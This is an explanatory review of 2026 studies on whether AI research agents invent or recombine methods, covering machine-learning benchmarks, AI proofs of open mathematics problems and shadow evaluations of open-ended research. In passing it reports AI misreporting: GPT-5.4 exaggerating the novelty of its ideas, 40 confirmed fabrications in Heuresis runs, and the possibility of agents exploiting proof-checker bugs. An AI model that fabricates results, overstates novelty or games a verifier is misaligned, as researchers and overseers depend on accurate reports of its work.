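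None of the 540 model submissions was labeled Invented, but better runs contained more than tuning. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, while most at every higher level were Composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model. Final submissions could leave out failed inventions, so Jaffe and Sherburn also labeled about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions there either.

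A language model made all these labels, and language models judge novelty poorly. They usually err by missing an earlier source, which would make too many submissions look invented. That error doesn't easily explain a count of zero, but a judge that accepts any loosely similar paper as a source could still produce one.

The experts didn't invent anything either, which makes the models' count of zero inventions much harder to interpret. That count doesn't show that agents can recombine but not invent, because the same reasoning would imply that researchers from leading laboratories can't invent.

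These tasks may lead anyone to recombine known methods. They have a fixed goal, quick scoring and a small budget, so trying a proven technique is usually a better choice than inventing one. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, supports this reading. Agents with more varied solutions did not do significantly better, but early convergence and focused exploration did predict good results.

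The other reading is that agents lack originality, and that the experts have it but had no occasion to use it. The experts also invented nothing, but this is weak evidence against that reading because they made only about two dozen submissions. Their true rate of invention could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, and the 8% labeled Modified is about two submissions. The upper limit for all 18 models together is about 0.6%, but most of them are older models. For any single model, with 30 submissions, the limit is about 10%. This comparison could therefore fail to show a difference even if experts invented something in one submission out of ten and the best model never did.

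### Asking agents for something new

If agents recombine known methods only because the task rewards it, they should do something else when asked for a new method. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for new methods in *MLS-Bench*. Each of its 140 tasks lets the agent change one component of a machine learning system, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's numbers during training). The agent gets the code of at least three strong human methods and has to beat them in at least three settings. It can't simply make the model larger, and copying the best known method would at most tie with it.

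On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The human averages in the table are below 50 because different methods are best on different measures. Agents could test their ideas up to three times before submitting.

| | All 12 areas | Optimization and theory | Robotics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 28.2 |
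| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 | 42.9 | 31.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 | 45.4 | 21.1 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 23.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 13.1 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents remain far from reliably surpassing human methods. This is true on average, but three of the five models beat the best human method in optimization and theory. The comparison also sets a high standard for the agents, because each human method was selected from years of work by a whole field.

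Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they were given and presented the result as new. The agents rarely introduced new components and usually didn't explain why those components should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 preferred careful tuning.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each human method. If *s* is the similarity to a method and β is that method's score, they compute

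q = Σ sβ / Σ s

For example, a submission with similarity 0.6 to a method that scores 50 and 0.2 to one that scores 10 has q = (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 = 40. Submissions with a higher q tended to score higher. Within single models, the link was significant for the three weakest but not for Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaker models' results therefore depended on which human method their submissions resembled. The stronger two may just have combined methods more skillfully, so this doesn't show that they invented more.

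Telling agents to optimize instead of inventing helped the weaker models but made little difference to the same two stronger models. Access to web search or to explanations of the human methods gave modest gains at best, so lack of knowledge wasn't the agents' main problem. More attempts helped only for a while. On the harder tasks, scores leveled off below the best human method, and two search techniques improved results in the visible settings but worsened them in a hidden one.

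*Heuresis* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to make agents search for novelty. It compares six search strategies on training language models, learning by trial and error, and making models forget specific material. A greedy strategy always builds on the best result so far. MAP-Elites keeps the best idea of each type, so an unusual idea can survive even when a conventional one scores higher. Two others search mainly for ideas that differ from earlier ones.

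Across 3,222 scored runs, no idea was rated "Original", and just a few had only minor similarity to earlier work. Only one of those reached the top ten by quality. The researchers could steer agents toward quality, variety or novelty, but not toward ideas that were both newer and better than before. They also confirmed 40 cases of fabrication among 1,628 of the runs.

This counts against the view that agents would invent readily if the task rewarded it. It doesn't show that people would do better, because *Heuresis* reports no human attempts, and most new ideas that people try also lose to a well-tuned standard method. A newer system, *IDEAgent* (2026), also pursues quality and diversity together, on the grounds that pursuing one alone produces either near-duplicates or trivial ideas.

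### A narrower range of ideas

Even if each idea is a reasonable combination, thousands of agents could narrow research by proposing similar ones. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this with 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to supply chains. For each idea, an agent was given five related papers and told to propose something novel. In four of the five scaffolds, it could also search for more papers.

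They measured the distance between the texts' embeddings, which is larger when two texts are less similar. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between two AI ideas and 0.599 between two human papers. AI ideas were also closer to their five starting papers (0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the next year's most common keywords, while those later papers covered 36.5%.

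The procedure probably accounts for part of both distance gaps. An idea based on five papers tends to lie between them, like an average, and averages vary less than the individual items. A later paper may also cite one of the five for a minor point and be about something else. A fairer test would give researchers the same five papers and ask them for an idea.

Four of the five models were small open ones, which might be another reason for the narrowness, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in variety. However, it was the only model to match later human papers on a rough estimate of citations.

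The AI ideas usually kept a research question from the starting papers and changed the method, which bears directly on research judgement. Only 10.5% posed a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them. A method missing from five papers isn't necessarily new to science, and without the same count for human papers we can't tell how unusual the pattern is.

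Agents in long projects also settle on a direction early. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the researchers whose unpublished papers were used said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, so the agents began sensibly. But the agents then committed to an approach too soon, even though their instructions required a minimum time for exploration. In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and abandoned it for the rest of the run. When the researchers restarted the agent from the same program with its memory erased, it tried the algorithm again, got it right and overtook the original run.

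*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that, in a single run, an agent became more cautious after failures. It suggests requiring the agent to try a new mechanism at regular intervals, even one unlikely to work. A scaffold that Li and colleagues improved automatically has a similar rule that the agent should consider a larger change when progress stalls. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Rules like this can help a stuck agent make progress, but rewriting a program in C is still a known technique.

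### What would decide between the two readings

A public contest shows that people do sometimes invent things for a task with a fixed score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR (2026) graded the idea behind each record by how far it was from obvious:

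- Shallow: upgrading a software library, or lowering one setting from 30 to 15.
- Moderate: an adaptation that requires expertise, such as increasing the batch size in three stages.
- Deep: a novel idea, or a surprising one from another field, such as feeding information about pairs of neighboring tokens into every layer.
- Breakthrough: a new contribution that others adopt widely. The example is Muon, an optimizer that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used.

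So a bounded task doesn't rule out invention. But Muon was one of 77 records, and many other attempts failed to set a record. If one submission in 77 were an invention, two dozen expert submissions would contain none 73% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the experts in TasteVal produced none, even if experts can invent. At the same rate, the models' 540 submissions would contain about seven inventions on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.1%.

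This only somewhat supports the view that agents are less original than people, because speedrun contributors could think for months and build on each other's records, while a TasteVal run ends after 40 hours of computing. Many of the 18 models are also old, and METR's "breakthrough" is a different category from "Invented".

Three further tests would be more decisive. The easiest is to check the judge's labels by giving it methods that researchers agree were inventions, such as Muon, and letting it search only literature published before each method. If the judge labels Muon "Composed", a count of zero inventions is weak evidence that the agents invented nothing.

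The second test is to collect more human submissions. If about 60 contained no inventions, that would put the experts' rate of invention below 5%. A few inventions among the new submissions would show that the tasks allow for originality that the models don't display.

The third is to change the tasks. Researchers could choose problems on which every known technique has stopped helping, give experts and agents the same generous amount of time, and tell both that the goal is a new method. If the experts invented new methods while the agents kept recombining known ones, the tasks could no longer explain the difference. If neither group invented anything, the tasks would still be too small to call for a new method.

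### Whether shallow improvements can sustain progress

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether agents can keep improving AI systems without new ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach. A second robot of the same height would then have almost nothing to do, but a second person with a ladder would still have apples to pick.

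Suppose an algorithm has 1,000 possible improvements and one generation of agents can find the easiest 300. The first team of agents finds them all, and a second team of the same generation adds nothing. If the next generation can find 450, it adds another 150. Progress jumps with each generation and then plateaus, so lasting progress depends on how fast the number of improvements agents can find grows, not on how many agents there are.

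Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance a problem by about a month of professional effort before they needed a better model or scaffold. This also explains why a success on an algorithm that only people have worked on may exaggerate what agents can do next, since the improvements that are easy for agents have not yet been made. In a later note on measuring agents' ability to optimize, METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research favor successes and are hard to generalize from.

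TasteVal's results partly fit the apple-picking model. AI models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their final scores have grown slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn say the progress they measured came from shallow and moderate optimization and may slow if further gains require deeper changes.

The supply of easy improvements will probably last for some time. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and 100 published techniques can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most are useless, but agents can test them far more cheaply than people can. As people invent new techniques, they also create more easy improvements for agents to find. An optimizer like Muon, for example, has its own settings to tune and may combine well with techniques that did not suit the optimizer it replaces.

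Opus 5.5 finished above the best expert through recombination, with no submission labeled Invented. So agents can outperform good researchers on bounded problems by using known ideas more efficiently. It is much less certain that progress could continue this way if people stopped supplying new ideas, because every agent in these studies drew on a literature that people were still adding to.

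## Open problems solved by AI

Open problems are the clearest test of whether an agent can go beyond reproducing known methods, because a solution nobody has found can't be in the training data. Answers in mathematics can also be checked conclusively. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and when a problem asks for a faster method, anyone can measure the improvement.

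Competition results are weaker evidence of research ability than solutions to open problems. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but those problems have known answers, as *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) points out.

An open problem is a reliable test of research ability only if someone has searched the literature for an existing solution and the developers have disclosed what people contributed. A problem may be listed as open only because the person who keeps the list hasn't heard of a solution. If the prompt contained the key idea, the agent only had to work out the details.

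### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others, without a literature search to check that the problems were still unsolved. These problems are conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* puts their number at 1,179, from minor curiosities to central questions. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

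Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of them years earlier. Finding those earlier solutions is useful because the papers may not mention Erdős, but it is a literature search rather than a new proof.

Mathematicians have since kept more careful records. Terence Tao of UCLA started a public table of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The table separates literature searches from new proofs, and divides the proofs by whether anyone has found comparable earlier work. An entry can change category when such work turns up. After GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281 in January 2026, readers noticed that the answer follows from two theorems published decades before.

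Other lists sort results by how much the AI did. A model may have produced the central argument, supplied one necessary step in a proof that people led, or only helped with searching and checking. Each result also needs a label for whether it is new, because a model can work entirely alone and produce something that turns out to be already known. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that by late March 2026 AI had helped to solve around 50 Erdős problems, some with no human involvement.

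### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

Epoch AI has turned open problems into a benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Mathematicians contribute unsolved problems, and each contributor writes a program that can verify a solution. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the hard part is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting and possible for a program to check. The last requirement excludes most questions that call for a long proof.

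Dahlgren reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved one of these problems, about networks whose links can join more than two points. A comment on Understanding AI from about August 2026 said AI had solved 3 of 50, mostly the less interesting ones. That count predates the year's largest results.

Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, solving it becomes a reproduction task for later models. Another test, First Proof, uses questions whose answers mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so the questions are known to be solvable.

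### What AlphaEvolve was first to do

A few words in a claim can determine whether a result is a first, even after a careful literature search. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that a verifier scores highly. Its best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. Google DeepMind called it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years.

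Those three words are essential, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The left side needs two multiplications. The right side needs only one new multiplication, because a₁a₂ is reused across a whole row of the answer and b₁b₂ down a whole column. For 4×4 matrices, this comes to 32 multiplications plus 16 shared ones. But the identity holds only if a₂b₂ = b₂a₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method fails when the entries are blocks. Strassen's method works on blocks, which is why people can apply it repeatedly to large matrices.

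| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Works on blocks | Works for complex numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | Yes |
| Strassen, 1969, used twice | 49 | Yes | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Yes |
| AlphaTensor (DeepMind), 2022 | 47 | Yes | No, only where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Yes |

A way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications was known 57 years before AlphaEvolve found its own. As far as anyone has shown, AlphaEvolve's method is the first that also works on blocks, where the entries are themselves matrices. The result is real, but calling it the first method with 48 multiplications credits AlphaEvolve with the wrong discovery.

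### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced ten more results in August. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company estimated that finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of papers at once.

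The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with Claude and released on November 20. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It limits how far the standard formula for counting prime numbers can be off. The formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference below any number *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million.

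Alpöge published no ordinary paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such code can compile perfectly and still prove a different statement, so other people had to check more than whether it ran. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities described the checks they finished the next day:

- They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
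- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

An AI agent could in principle exploit a bug in a proof checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that people found a number of such bugs in 2026, but hasn't seen an agent exploit one without being told to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

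Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes it as a warm-up for the most famous question in computer science, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a vast number of products. There are methods that compute the determinant quickly, but the new theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported that both proofs come with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who also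 studies this field, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Counting only the most-discussed problems keeps trivial results from inflating the figure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard, using lists of problems that existed beforehand, such as the Millennium problems, but calls the measure crude.

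### How well the proofs meet the two conditions

Number theorists had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and would have known of a published one, so the literature search is as thorough as it could be. Unpublished work is harder to exclude, as in the enzyme dispute. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*, readers soon reported problems in the draft, so it doesn't count as an earlier solution.

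It is less clear how much the human contributed. Alpöge spent months working with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

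OpenAI's October release is better evidence on that point, because most of its results came from a single prompt. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results. A prompt that only states the problem is very different from one that also names the right approach, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kind was used for the other 362.

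The October results were also less certain to be correct than the Riemann proof. Only 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which asks authors to disclose their use of AI. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write the declaration, says some people still hide their use of AI.

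### New results and new methods

A proof checker can establish that a result is correct, but not whether the proof contains a new method that people could use on other problems. Mathematicians often care more about the method than the result. In a post from September 2026, Tao argued that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would have little direct physical use, because engineers already simulate fluids well. He worried that an AI-generated solution could settle the problem but spoil it as a source of further advances.

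Tao later ranked three of November's results by how well people had "digested" them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The most digested was a readable proof that an idealized, frictionless fluid can develop infinitely extreme motion in finite time. The second was a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. Its general strategy is clear: find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected paths, so the result was new but the overall strategy was known. An earlier result on fluids by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also with significant AI input, likewise extended an approach that Tao credits to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

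The Riemann proof came last because nobody could yet read it as an argument. In March, Tao had said people prize such problems because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. At first look, the proof seems to use the full power of the Langlands program, a wide set of links between number theory and other fields. A number theorist quoted by Quanta said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

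This could mean that the proof contains a deep new connection, or that it assembles known theory on a scale no person could manage. Its length doesn't help us decide. The library builds directly only on Mathlib, so it must also prove any established theory that Mathlib lacks, which may account for much of its 17 million lines. Alpöge's short written outline hasn't helped either. One expert told Quanta, "It reads like it was written by an insane person." Kai Williams (2026) seems right to conclude, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that it is still impossible to say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

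A written explanation can also mislead. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The theorem holds either way, but anyone learning the method from the written version may be studying an argument that no proof checker has verified.

The October papers are easier to read, and the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized his own work in them. His favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a more flexible object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique was already known, but recognizing that it applied to these two problems was new and surprised even Sauer.

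### Does AI only recombine?

In 2026, AI produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which nobody had known how to prove, and the proofs have been checked. Some people say that AI only recombines known things. If this means that AI can't get beyond results people have already reached, these proofs refute it.

Luck can't explain the record either. The Bayes calculation assumed that a system that only reproduces known methods has a 1% chance of stumbling on one that nobody knew. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems in October, so such a system would have solved about 40. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234. The 1% was a guess, and some of the 4,000 may have been fairly easy problems that few people had attempted, but that can't explain the most famous results.

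Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, which counts against the milder complaint that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Finding one can take little insight, because a single failing number disproves a statement about all whole numbers and a fast system can search through many candidates. But AI results don't lean toward counterexamples any more than human ones do. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples accounted for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Finding a counterexample can also take more than brute search. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

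It is much more plausible that AI proofs consist mostly of known techniques in new combinations. Sauer's trick and the Navier–Stokes strategy both fit this description, but so does a great deal of human mathematics. Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Recombination should not be dismissed as minor if it can prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

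AI may still fall short of the best mathematicians in creating techniques that others go on to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 October papers and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with these ideas once they understood them. This is an expert's expectation, and it will take years to test. One reasonable way would be to count how often later papers on other problems use a construction that first appeared in an AI proof. Until then, there is reason for doubt because agents rarely produced new methods in machine learning tasks, though those tasks gave them much less reason to look for any.

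### Fields without a decisive check

The strongest reason to expect this ability to carry over to other research is that an agent must make many good choices to complete a long proof. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but the agent has to choose which approaches to pursue and which intermediate statements to try to prove. These choices resemble the ones a scientist makes between experiments. Some other research is also close to mathematics. Kai Williams points out that the optimization needed to improve AI models seems similar.

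On the other hand, a checker makes mistakes easy to correct. Suppose an argument has 50 steps and each has a 2% chance of containing an error that the agent overlooks. All 50 will be right only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With a checker, the agent finds out which step failed and tries again, so errors don't accumulate. Developers can also use the checker in training, rewarding a model for each valid proof. Historians and biologists have no equivalent, nor do AI researchers whose experiments give noisy results. Williams therefore thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

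The problems were also unusually well prepared, since Riemann and Erdős had already decided what was worth asking and stated it exactly. Solving them is therefore very limited evidence that AI can choose questions. Burnham doubted that AI systems were good at finding problems for Epoch AI's benchmark, although the benchmark's requirements are unnatural.

In computer security, an AI system can produce many verifiably correct findings without producing equally many important ones. A researcher can often demonstrate a software vulnerability by using it to break into a test system. METR found that the number of known vulnerabilities was growing quickly, with AI credited for most of the increase in some projects. The number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly, as, generally, did the number in the more severe categories.

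AI's record in mathematics should carry over best to fields where results can be measured quickly and reliably, such as making software faster, and less well as checking becomes slower. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, roughly 9%. That rate is valuable when a computer can pick out the valid proofs, but it would be of little use if each answer took six months to check in a laboratory.

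## Open-ended research questions

Many research questions are open-ended, meaning that they have no fixed metric, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer before looking for one. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, stayed unproved for 167 years, but mathematicians always agreed on what would settle it.

Suppose someone asks whether the program that learned to land the spacecraft is safer than one an engineer wrote by hand. "Safer" could mean fewer crashes on average, fewer crashes in strong wind, or crashes that do less damage. The researcher has to choose a meaning, then decide which conditions to test and how many flights would be convincing. If the learned program crashes less often but in ways nobody can predict, the researcher may have to rethink the question.

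A verifier can't test research ability on open-ended questions, because whoever writes the verifier has already made the most important decisions. For example, someone who writes a script to count soft landings in a side wind has decided what "safer" means, and the agent only has to raise the count. Scoring just the final yes-or-no verdict doesn't work either, since an agent that guessed would pass half the time. Somebody has to read the work and judge whether the agent's choices were sensible, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

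### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test agents on open-ended research questions. They gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the answers. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study. Co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute came up with the idea, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team.

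Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas question is whether developers can break a language model's personality down into traits, such as formality or caution, and control each trait by changing the model's weights.

The TabPFN question is about networks that make predictions from tables of data. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict which patients will need intensive care. If the hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm has to work without data on what happened to the new patients.

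The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a computing budget they thought sufficient. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors and web access. It could delegate work to other agents, and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from an agent that saw only the finished paper.

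No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected it to happen. (Twelve collaborators made predictions in total.) The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw.

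The reviewers thought much less of the research:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "Reject" and 1 means "Strong Reject". The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance.

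The papers had some merit. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews, and the Personas agent had a surprising minor result: training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully in general. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless found five recurring failures in the logs:

- Poor judgement about what a good paper needs. The Personas agent picked its five main traits by hand and measured them mostly by counting typical words. A model trained on formal text will use formal words, so the measure was close to circular.
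- Uncreative responses to criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".
- Failure to start over. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed course again.
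- Poor awareness of resources. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Forgetting instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The TabPFN paper shows how an agent can run experiments correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. After its early attempts failed, the agent argued that no alarm based on the network's internal workings could beat one that ignores them. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work, so the results were probably right. Nguyen objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that none could succeed.

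The AI reviewers had spotted many of the same problems, and one also criticized the "hand-picked" traits. But they listed serious problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on this reviewer alone. Two bad papers aren't enough to show whether the stricter reviewers judge research well or reject everything.

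For the repeat, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and it had little left when it began to test its best one on a larger scale. The experiments were again too small and the paper contributed nothing new. One improvement was that the agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

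### How much the grades can show

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa said in a side comment that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but the agent had never seen Africa's paper, so it would be unfair to mark it down for that. A circular measure, however, is a flaw whichever approach the grader prefers, and the agents' own reviewers raised several of the same objections.

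The lack of a human comparison seems a bigger problem. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and nobody asked outside researchers to try them in six days. A capable outsider might also have received a 2. The grades therefore show that the agents' work fell well short of a good conference paper, but not how the agents compare with people given the same time.

The study covered only two questions. It also required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. They don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a known score.

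They planned to repeat the experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but apparently had not published any results by early December 2026. They describe similar work in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who used specialized AI systems to write full papers and asked experts to compare these with human originals. The originals were already published, so an AI system might recall or look up the answer. But the experts hadn't written the originals, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

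### Newer models on scientists' questions

Models have changed a lot since Opus 4.8. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best evidence on newer models comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet.

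About half of the 15 proposals are exploratory. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. It has to work out which experiment would show this, but the task is less open-ended than a shadow evaluation because a scientist has already described a satisfactory answer. The agents received all the conditions in advance and had no time limit. If one stopped early, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds.

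None of the 135 papers from nine agents met every condition. GPT-6 Astra did best. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the honesty checks, one was complete, and none met every condition in the scientist's scientific standard. If 90% of those conditions were enough, four of its papers would meet the standard, as would three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

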